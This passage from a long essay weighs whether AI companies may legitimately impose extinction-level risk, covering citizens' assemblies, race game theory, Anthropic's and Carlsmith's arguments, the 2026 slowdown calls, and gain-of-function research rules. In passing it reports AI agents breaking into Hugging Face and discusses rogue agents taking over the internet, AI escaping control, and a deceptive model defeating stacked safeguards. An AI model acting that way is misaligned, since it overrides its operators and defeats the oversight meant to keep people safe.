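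Lovely replied that any legitimate democratic process for a technology this transformative would begin by deciding whether to build it. In his view, Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else and is offering the public, at most, some later input. Amodei told CBS that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, but that this would take years. He has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the technology may arrive well before governments are ready to govern it.

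Lovely is too confident about what a democratic process would decide. He writes that nobody would vote for AGI if given the chance, and asks whether any public would choose a technology designed to replace its labour. Voters might answer differently if asked about a technology designed to cure cancer. But his main objection does not depend on how people would vote, because even a developer that expected to win would need to hold the vote before claiming a mandate.

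Amodei could say that he obeys the law, that he has asked governments for more oversight, and that one company's withdrawal would not give the public a vote. These are fair points about Anthropic's conduct, but they don't show that anyone has authorised the risk. His critics also seem to have missed how strict his own principle is. He wrote in the same post that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He meant this as an argument against rule by AI, but if it also applies to companies, neither faster cures nor a safer lead over China can excuse a developer from getting legitimate permission.

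### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly for frontier AI. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the wider population, and the members hear evidence and debate before making recommendations. The members of this assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the labs and national governments. The assembly would help set the pace of AI development, and Landemore and Tang expect it to be more effective than appeals to slow down.

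A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include about 175 each from China and India, 40 from the United States and three from Malawi. No group chosen on that scale has had power over a technology, but Taiwan has used random selection on a smaller problem. Tang has described how the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers in 2024 to ask what to do about fraudulent deepfake advertisements. It then chose a statistically representative group of 447 people and seated them at tables of ten. AI helped run the discussions, and participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea went further.

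Landemore and Tang think the assembly could help labs and governments that want to slow down but do not trust each other. They compare this to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone would rather share the stag, and a hunter leaves only out of fear that someone else will leave first. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

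To see how much trust this takes, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each lab, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while someone else races is worth 0. A lab should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all its rivals will too. With four rivals, each 80% likely to keep its word, that chance is 0.8^4, or 41%, so the lab should race. If each rival is 90% likely to keep its word, the chance is 66% and the lab should slow down. A small increase in trust can therefore change what every lab does.

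Landemore and Tang write that assurance needs both verification and a witness whom all parties believe. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems, which would help with verification. But the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which gives a rival company little reason to be reassured and the Chinese government even less. An assembly that belonged to no lab or country could be a more credible witness.

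The plan works only if the parties prefer a shared slowdown to being ahead. If racing alone were worth 5 rather than 2, a lab that was certain its rivals had slowed down would race even harder. Trump's remark about winning suggests that some of the people in charge would rather be ahead.

An assembly also has to make good decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss, is a traditional argument that it would. If 447 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of choosing the right answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Real voters are not independent, because they read the same news and persuade each other. On an unfamiliar technology, they may all make the same mistake. Hearing from experts on several sides should help. The theorem also assumes that there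 is a right answer, which is more plausible for the size of a risk than for whether humanity should accept it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers for focusing on lotteries and deliberation, and recommends more attention to the enduring publics that shape collective behaviour. A political party or trade union can keep up pressure for decades, whereas an assembly disbands after its final session. This is a good reason not to rely on an assembly alone, particularly when the companies it would restrain are permanent and rich.

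Landemore's own plan of August 2026 is more cautious about authority. She proposes a quick worldwide consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, then online debates, and finally national assemblies and referendums leading to a global assembly, which the United Nations would naturally convene. The resulting constitution for AI would be about as binding as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. She admits that a document based on chatbot users' views would have limited legitimacy, but answers that the men who wrote early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected that.

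By Lazar and Pascal's standard, a body that nobody has to obey provides input rather than control. It could still be a useful witness in a stag hunt, because a witness only needs to be believed. To authorise a risk, though, an assembly would need the power to refuse, which governments would have to grant. An earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas, described by Democracy Without Borders, came closer to control by adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's appointed board or replacing the board with one. That might have given the assembly real power over OpenAI, but none over Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

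### What legislatures have not forbidden

A defender of the developers can say that the public has already decided, because legislatures could forbid AGI and have not done so. In a free society, people may do whatever the law allows without first holding a public vote, as bakers do when they open shops.

For the gravest dangers, however, democracies usually require permission first. A company must obtain a licence before starting up a nuclear reactor, even if no law forbids that particular reactor. Legislatures have not yet created a comparable licence for AGI, and their inaction could reflect approval, lobbying or a failure to keep up. The House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, but a debate without a vote in favour does not amount to permission.

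The objection is stronger when an elected government has considered the matter openly. By October 2026 the Trump administration had rejected calls for a slowdown, as Hendrix reports, although polls found most Americans uneasy about the pace. Because voters can punish the administration at an election, as they could not punish Altman, its decision gives American developers some authority to continue. How much authority it gives depends on whether voters knew what they were accepting. Austin complains that executives and officials are making these choices in backroom meetings, and a government can hardly claim public support for a risk that its president called a hoax in September.

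### People in other countries

Americans are about 4% of the people at risk. If Congress voted unanimously to let a company build superintelligence, it would be authorising a danger to nearly eight billion people who can't elect or remove its members. Countries already expose their neighbours to risk, by burning coal for example, but those neighbours haven't agreed to that either, which is why governments negotiate treaties about it. Amodei's joint governance by democracies would include more people than a decision in Washington but would leave out China and much of Africa.

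In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) argues that voluntary pledges by AI companies are not enough, because a company that stopped first would fall behind rivals that had promised nothing. She wants shared international rules and points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. She says investors made managers replace harmful refrigerants only after the treaty set a date for ending their use. A treaty on superintelligence could bind companies through their own governments. It would be much harder to negotiate, because countries may expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power, which none expected of refrigerants.

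### People who lose the vote

If 60% of humanity voted to accept a 10% risk of extinction, 3.2 billion people would face it against their will. Even with a 90% majority, 800 million would. A majority might also vote for a launch whose benefits barely reached the farmer's village, which would be unfair however large the majority was.

Rawls's principle rules out some of these decisions, because it requires a constitution that protects everyone's basic rights, even against a majority. A fair procedure could also forbid a launch without shared benefits, or require more than a bare majority. But under a 90% rule, slightly more than a tenth of the voters could deny the dying patient a cure. These safeguards would not satisfy someone who thinks that only personal agreement can make a lethal risk permissible. Defenders of public authorisation can answer that the losers had an equal say, which no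 developer has offered them, and that someone loses whichever way the decision goes.

### Speed

AI companies release new models within months, while a treaty can take a decade. In a February 2026 interview quoted by Lovely, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this yet because "the legislative process is so slow". He has a point about detailed rules, which could be out of date before a parliament passed them. But the question of whether to build superintelligence at all does not change with every release, and the public could have begun discussing it years ago. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse for developers than for a doctor in an emergency, because developers set much of the pace themselves.

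*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests dividing the work between an assembly and officials. The assembly would meet before any crisis and set the limits within which officials could act, so that they could respond quickly without inventing their own mandate. It could decide, for example, that no company may let an AI system design its successor until outside experts have agreed that people could still shut the successor down. Officials could enforce that rule within hours, and an assembly could later review whether they had acted legitimately. Officials would still need to find out quickly what a company's newest system could do, and would depend heavily on the company or on evaluators with access to the system for this information.

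## The view that someone less careful would build it anyway

A treaty or a citizens' assembly could take years, and a company that stopped work to wait for one might see a rival build superintelligence first. Suppose a drunk man is about to fire a revolver at a sleeping friend, with bullets in three of its six chambers. A sober guest can't get the gun away from him, but he agrees to let her fire her own revolver instead, which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. She fires at someone who never agreed to it, but she cuts the sleeper's chance of dying from 50% to 17%.

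Developers who take the danger seriously defend their work in a similar way:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not this company does.
2. The total risk is lower with a careful company at the front than without one.
3. The company therefore reduces the danger people face, even though its own product is dangerous.
4. A company that reduces the danger to people does not wrong them by building the product.

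Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended this strategy in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He said a frontier company can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can also attract staff by behaving responsibly, which pushes rivals to do the same, and it can study powerful models and warn the world about them. Karnofsky is not neutral, since his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president.

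If all four steps are right, this argument avoids the main objection to Bostrom's argument. The company doesn't have to show that a farmer in Malawi will ever receive a new medicine, because it has made the farmer safer. The farmer could still resent being in the power of a company that answers to nobody in Malawi, but closing the company would only leave the farmer in more danger from another one.

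### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025, Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was taking a job at a company that he thought might help to destroy humanity. He is a philosopher who had studied AI risk for years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and he was going to help write Claude's constitution. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human.

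Carlsmith thinks no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is either to get lucky or to have less advanced AI systems solve the problem, although people would struggle to check those systems' work. So he denies that medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety research. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might build superintelligence anyway. He adds that people can use this argument badly, for example by saying that others will build it and that they themselves want to be part of the action.

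A company that relies on this justification has to want its rivals to be stopped, even if that means it must stop too. The sober guest may fire only because nobody can disarm the drunk man. If the police arrive, she has to help them and hand over her own gun. Carlsmith therefore says that Anthropic should be ready to support and join efforts to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He calls this "capability restraint" and wants it to be global and enforceable. If a company lobbied against a law that would stop all its rivals, it could no longer use them to justify its own work.

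The justification also fails if the company raises the total risk. Carlsmith does not think Anthropic should shut down now, but he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite commercial pressure.

For now, Carlsmith judges that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and he thinks the AI industry would be worse without it. But he warns that anyone making this comparison must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be writing regulations or testing models for a government. One reader of his post objected that Carlsmith could do more good by working toward an international treaty.

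### When a careful company lowers the risk

Whether a careful company lowers the total risk depends on how much it speeds up everyone else. A simple example rests on four invented assumptions:

- Without the careful company, a careless one builds superintelligence in ten years.
- The careless company's version would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe if it were ready today, and safety research lowers that risk by a tenth each year.
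- The careful company's version would be half as dangerous as the careless company's at any given date.
- If the careful company joins the race, the competition brings superintelligence forward by s years, and the careful company finishes first with probability p.

If the careful company stays out, the risk is 40% × 0.9^10, or 13.9%. If it joins, the risk is:

40% × 0.9^(10 − s) × (1 − p/2)

| Chance that the careful company finishes first | Risk if superintelligence comes 2 years sooner | Risk if it comes 4 years sooner |
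|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.6% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 12.9% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 15.1% | 18.6% |

A company certain to win could shorten the timetable by up to 6.6 years and still reduce the risk. With an even chance of winning, it could shorten it by only 2.7 years, and with a one-in-four chance, by only 1.3. To illustrate the downside of racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suppose in *Against racing to AGI* that it doubles the speed of AI development, so researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI systems. Here, development would take five years instead of ten, and the careful company would need at least an 82% chance of winning to justify taking part.

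The careful company might also become less careful under pressure. If competition left its product four-fifths as dangerous as the careless one's, it could take off only one year, given an even chance of winning. But its rivals might copy its methods, as Karnofsky hopes, and then it could do a lot of good even if it lost the race. If copying made the careless company's product a quarter safer, the careful one could take off about 4.5 years instead of 2.7.

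Several companies can make the same argument in turn. OpenAI's founders worried about Google's lead in AI, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic because they wanted a more careful company. If three newcomers each took two years off the timetable, superintelligence would arrive in four years. Even if the most careful company were then certain to win, the risk would be 13.1%, barely lower than if none of them had joined.

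A defender of racing could say that the lost years would have added little to safety, because researchers learn most about it from the most advanced systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true of technical research. But they list several dangers that good engineering alone would not remove, including a war to stop a rival from reaching AGI first, deliberate misuse, and people gradually handing power to AI systems. Protection against these depends on laws, treaties and changes in public habits, and a more powerful AI model does little to speed up negotiations between the United States and China.

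### Whether rivals would race regardless

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also challenge the assumption that somebody will build AGI whatever anyone else does. They ask whether racing serves the interests of the countries, rather than the companies, involved. The usual argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs of this kind and revise them twice. They use the numbers only to show which outcomes a country prefers.

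| Outcome for one country | Usual argument for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When countries race each other, the dangers of hurrying reduce the value of racing. Racing alone is also less attractive, because reaching AGI first might not let a country dominate the others, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

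That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because on their final figures racing is exactly as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. In the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe, racing while the rival holds back is worse than both holding back, for instance because the winner might lose control of its own AI. A country that trusts its rival enough should then hold back.

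Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than losing to a rival. If a race between both sides were so dangerous that its value fell to −1, then on their final figures holding back would be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of racing is therefore about how likely a race is to kill everyone and how bad it would be to lose.

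Their better argument is that a country's choice affects its rival's. A government that races makes others fear being left behind, so a prediction that everyone will race can be self-fulfilling. They cite 2025 research that found no good evidence that China was racing to build AGI. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they think no such rival exists.

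Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a race between governments, and call the second the "best excuse" for the first. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would take that excuse away from American companies, though they would still have to worry about each other.

### Companies that want to race

In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, everyone would rather hold back together than race together. Karnofsky thinks this is false of AI, because many of the people involved do not believe in the risks or are content to take them. If Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, he told Wiblin, they would say "This is awesome!" because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who wanted to win. He compared Anthropic to someone fighting off tigers in the wilderness, who can hardly be accused of betraying an agreement with them. Carlsmith similarly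 says that setting a good example does not help if some competitors plan to charge ahead regardless.

Karnofsky estimates that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his fears left the industry. But he counts mainly the loss of their labour, and people who leave can also influence the public and governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, credits the resignation of a single employee, Coxon, with bringing the safety debate to public attention. If hundreds of senior researchers resigned and gave the same reason, the effect could be much larger than that of losing their labour alone.

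If Karnofsky is right about his competitors, promises and reassurance will not be enough, because a company that likes racing is not doing it out of fear. Governments would have to force it to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which shows whether others are keeping an agreement, from enforcement, which penalizes breaking it. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit that few people have made concrete proposals. Karnofsky sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy and rules that bind everyone. His claim about reckless rivals therefore gives a careful company a stronger reason to support such rules.

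### Whether a company can cite a race it helped to start

In Karnofsky's analogy, the tigers were in the wilderness before anyone arrived. Carlsmith says that Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, helped to speed up AI in the past, and he gives Amodei's work on OpenAI's early GPT models as an example. He also mentions evidence that some early investors understood Anthropic to have promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He thinks the company did take costly steps to hold back but later stopped doing so.

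A company's part in causing a danger does not settle what it should do now. A man who carelessly sets fire to a building should still break down a neighbour's door to rescue the people inside. Likewise, if Anthropic's presence really makes everyone safer, leaving the AI race would not make up for having helped to start it.

But the man cannot cite the fire to avoid paying for the door. Similarly, English law generally denies the defence of duress to someone who chose to join a violent gang and then committed a robbery because the gang threatened him. A company that knowingly helped to start a race has a weak excuse if it says that competitors forced it to endanger people. It should also give up more to end the race than a company that had no part in it, for example by accepting limits on its own models before its rivals do.

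The company might answer that somebody else would have scaled up language models within a few years. That may be true, but it only applies the argument from rivals to an earlier stage of the race, and a company could reuse it after every release. The reply also gets weaker if the company is still speeding up the race. If each new Claude model pushes OpenAI to release its next one sooner, Anthropic is helping to create the pressure it cites in its defence.

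### The employees' letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were openly discussing how to slow down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The same week, OpenAI said that no single lab should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules.

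In late July, employees of several rival companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, but the signers wanted the means to do so if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

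The letter is evidence that Karnofsky's picture of eager racers is incomplete, since senior people at Anthropic's main competitor also wanted a way to slow down. The pressure they describe is closer to that of a stag hunt, in which people who would rather cooperate give up because they fear others will. But by the evening of 28 July, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's had signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces. The rest may have disagreed, feared for their careers or not seen the letter yet. Mowshowitz also noted that Elon Musk's xAI was missing, and one determined company could be enough to spoil a voluntary slowdown.

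### The September calls to slow down

In early September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He warned that a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wrote of his proposals for a safer pace that "we owe it to humanity to try".

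Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Karnofsky had expected competitors to celebrate if Anthropic slowed down, but in public they did the opposite. However, Anthropic had not stopped competing, so they were agreeing to a proposal that had not yet required them to give anything up.

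The only step that Amodei promised to take alone was the employee-like access for outside evaluators. He made the slowdown itself depend on coordination, first among companies and democratic governments and then with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the international agreements he proposed, from the easiest to the hardest:

- Countries ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
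- They test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body.
- They set a speed limit on AI systems that can improve themselves.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. If so, American companies have less reason to fear a speed limit than they imply when they warn about China. But his point applies to countries that slow down together, and a company that slowed down alone could lose more.

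There is some evidence that one company can slow down by itself, at least briefly. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and in August it said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. It also postponed going public, and Altman said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Yet it released GPT-6 Astra in early September. A delay of weeks shows that a leading company can slow down a little, but not that it could hold off on development for the years that safety research might need.

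Amodei's colleague Sarah Heck asked for a national testing law that could block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe. This comes close to what Carlsmith thinks Anthropic owes, because the law could stop Anthropic too. She also wanted to block sales of the best chips to China, which could give American companies room to slow down but could equally help them win. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Three state lawmakers wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The federal government was less receptive, and Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

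### The November statement on Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a broad group of public figures released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good" and of weakening its safety pledges, which until February included a commitment to pause. The signers include the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton, R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny.

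The statement is poor evidence that restraint is possible, because its supporters united against Anthropic without agreeing on how fast anyone should build AI. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster technological progress. Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, also signed it.

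The statement also does not refute the argument from rivals, since the signers do not say whether people would be safer if Anthropic closed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had written in October that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. The signers' accusation is a stronger objection to the idea that such a company wrongs nobody. If Anthropic races to be first and also weakens the promises that were supposed to make it more careful than its rivals, it loses much of its claim to be reducing the danger.

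Anthropic went public the next day. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it raised a record sum of more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic ever left the race, as Carlsmith thinks it may one day have to, its new shareholders could lose most of that money.

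## What a justification must contain: the dispute over gain-of-function research

In late 2011 an American advisory board had to recommend whether two journals should publish a pair of experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Two teams of virologists had made it pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The teams had done this to learn whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident with the new strains would start one.

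Virologists, ethicists and officials have argued ever since about what researchers must show before they expose the public to a risk like this. Nobody makes AI developers justify the risks they impose before they start work, but this dispute is a good guide to what their justification would need to contain.

### From the ferret experiments to a funding ban

Gain-of-function research here means experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the American rules for it. An advisory board first wanted journals to publish two papers without the details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it backed full publication instead, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments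 for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

In 2014 US government laboratories reported several accidents, one of which had contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. That October the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while officials worked out a policy. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new review framework. By January 2019 the department had approved new experiments without telling the public or describing how it had decided, according to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*.

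A 2024 policy combined these rules with those for other biological research that people could misuse. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited agencies from funding seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the results could seriously harm society. An independent body will review borderline proposals. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the suspensions continue at least until then.

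The ban has critics on both sides. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the wording is so unclear that the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

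### Two estimates of one risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the funding pause and complained that both sides had relied on arguments without numbers. They offered a sample calculation for flu:

1. American laboratories working at the second-highest safety level had recorded four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years. Each laboratory therefore had at least a 0.2% chance of an infection in any year.
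2. An infected worker had a 5 to 60% chance of starting an outbreak that nobody could contain.
3. Multiplying these gives each laboratory a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year.
4. A flu pandemic would infect 24 to 38% of a world population of seven billion and kill between 1 and 60% of those infected.
5. The expected toll is therefore between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for every year that one laboratory does this work.

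They estimate that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits the expected toll of 2,000 at the bottom of their final range. The top of that range is still 700 times as high, mainly because nobody knows how deadly a new strain would be.

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) applied the same accident rate to a research programme of ten laboratories working for ten years and calculated a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection.

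Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams, reached a very different estimate for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he pointed out that none of the four recorded infections involved a virus. He therefore started from a risk of less than 1 in 70,000 a year for each worker and reduced it to account for his laboratory's safeguards. He then lowered the 5 to 60% chance that an infection would spread.

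| Reason for lowering the estimate | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 | Usual effectiveness of flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Reported effectiveness of the drugs |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated staff | 100 | His assumption, drawing on earlier studies |
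| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 | One contact at home instead of about 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | His judgement |

Fouchier estimated that a laboratory used by ten people would produce an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate was 0.1% a year, or once in 1,000 years, which is 33 million times as often.

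Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly every step. The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is close to zero. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by 2,044, or 0.15%, which is not far below the 0.2% they had used. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary and said there were no data behind the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought, based on clinical studies, that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, and only if someone noticed the infection in time.

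Their best objection concerns exposures that nobody notices. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless or less dangerous than it was. A worker who does not know about an exposure takes no antiviral drugs and does not quarantine. If quarantine makes an outbreak 100 times less likely but one exposure in 20 goes unnoticed, the average risk falls only about 17-fold. The antiviral drugs fail in the same cases, so multiplying the two reductions together understates the risk. AI developers would make a similar mistake if they multiplied together the failure rates of several safeguards that a single deceptive model could defeat at once.

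Without the three largest factors, Fouchier's method gives one outbreak in about 330,000 years. That is still a small risk for one laboratory, so he may have been right that his was much safer than average. But a reader who sees only "33 billion years" cannot tell that three round numbers made the figure about 100,000 times larger.

Fouchier also argued that a ferret-adapted virus would probably spread less well among people than among ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would reduce the benefit of the research as well as the danger, because the research was meant to show which natural viruses threatened humans. If ferret experiments are a poor guide to human pandemics, health officials who rely on them may watch the wrong viruses. An AI company owes the same consistency. It can't promise that its next system will transform medicine and then base its safety case on a much lower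 estimate of what the system can do.

The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits independently. Gryphon put the annual chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Its estimate covers the whole country's research, but even the lower figure would require more than 600,000 laboratories with Fouchier's estimated risk.

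Good data on laboratory accidents did not exist, so Gryphon could not narrow its fifty-fold range by much. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked at the firm, called for basic research to fill this gap. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's figures to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies the results by four to include other countries. The chance of a pandemic over ten years is then between 1 in 600 and 1 in 13. More data might show which figure is nearer the truth, but could not show whether people should accept either risk.

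### What reviewers have required

The National Institutes of Health also commissioned an ethical analysis from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, proposed eight principles for judging a study:

- Research imperative: the question it addresses should be important.
- Proportionality: it should be likely to answer the question and to bring benefits that outweigh the risks.
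- Minimisation of risks: no less risky research should be equally beneficial, and the researchers should take reasonable precautions.
- Manageability of risks: people should be able to control the consequences if something goes wrong.
- Justice: the risks should not fall mainly on people who are unlikely to benefit, and people who suffer harm should receive compensation.
- Democracy: decisions should reflect the public's values and its attitude to risk.
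- Evidence: decision-makers should seek better evidence on all these matters, including what the public thinks.
- International engagement: other countries face the risks too, so their acceptance matters.

Selgelid placed each study on a spectrum from admirable to unacceptable rather than using his principles as pass-or-fail tests, so strength on one principle can make up for weakness on another. In particular, he thought that people should be more willing to accept unmanageable risks if the research is very important.

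American funding rules were less flexible. Under the 2013 framework for H5N1, a proposal had to meet seven conditions. The virus had to be one that could arise naturally, the research question had to matter greatly to public health, and there had to be no feasible, less risky way to answer it. Researchers had to be able to manage the risks of both accidents and deliberate misuse, they had to expect to share the results widely, and the funding had to allow proper oversight.

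The 2017 framework extended this approach to any pathogen that was likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. Reviewers had to find that:

- independent experts judged the research scientifically sound;
- the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic;
- the potential benefits justified the risks;
- no equally effective method was safer;
- the researchers and their institution could work safely and respond quickly to accidents;
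- they would communicate the results responsibly;
- the funding allowed continuing oversight;
- the research was ethically justifiable.

Epstein thinks the most important condition is that nature could produce the pathogen, and regrets that the 2024 policy left it out. If a virus would never arise in nature, research on it protects people only from a danger that the research itself creates. Superintelligence will not arise in nature either. A company that says it must build advanced AI to learn how to make it safe therefore has to show that someone else would probably build it. AI companies point to less careful rivals much as defenders of the ferret experiments pointed to natural evolution, and both claims need evidence.

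### Safer ways to the same benefit

Lipsitch and Galvani based their objection to the ferret experiments on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for research on human subjects that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. Under the code, an experiment's risk must not exceed its humanitarian importance, and its results must be "unprocurable by other methods". Lipsitch and Galvani argued that these rules, which protect volunteers who can refuse to take part, should apply even more strongly to research that endangers people who never volunteered.

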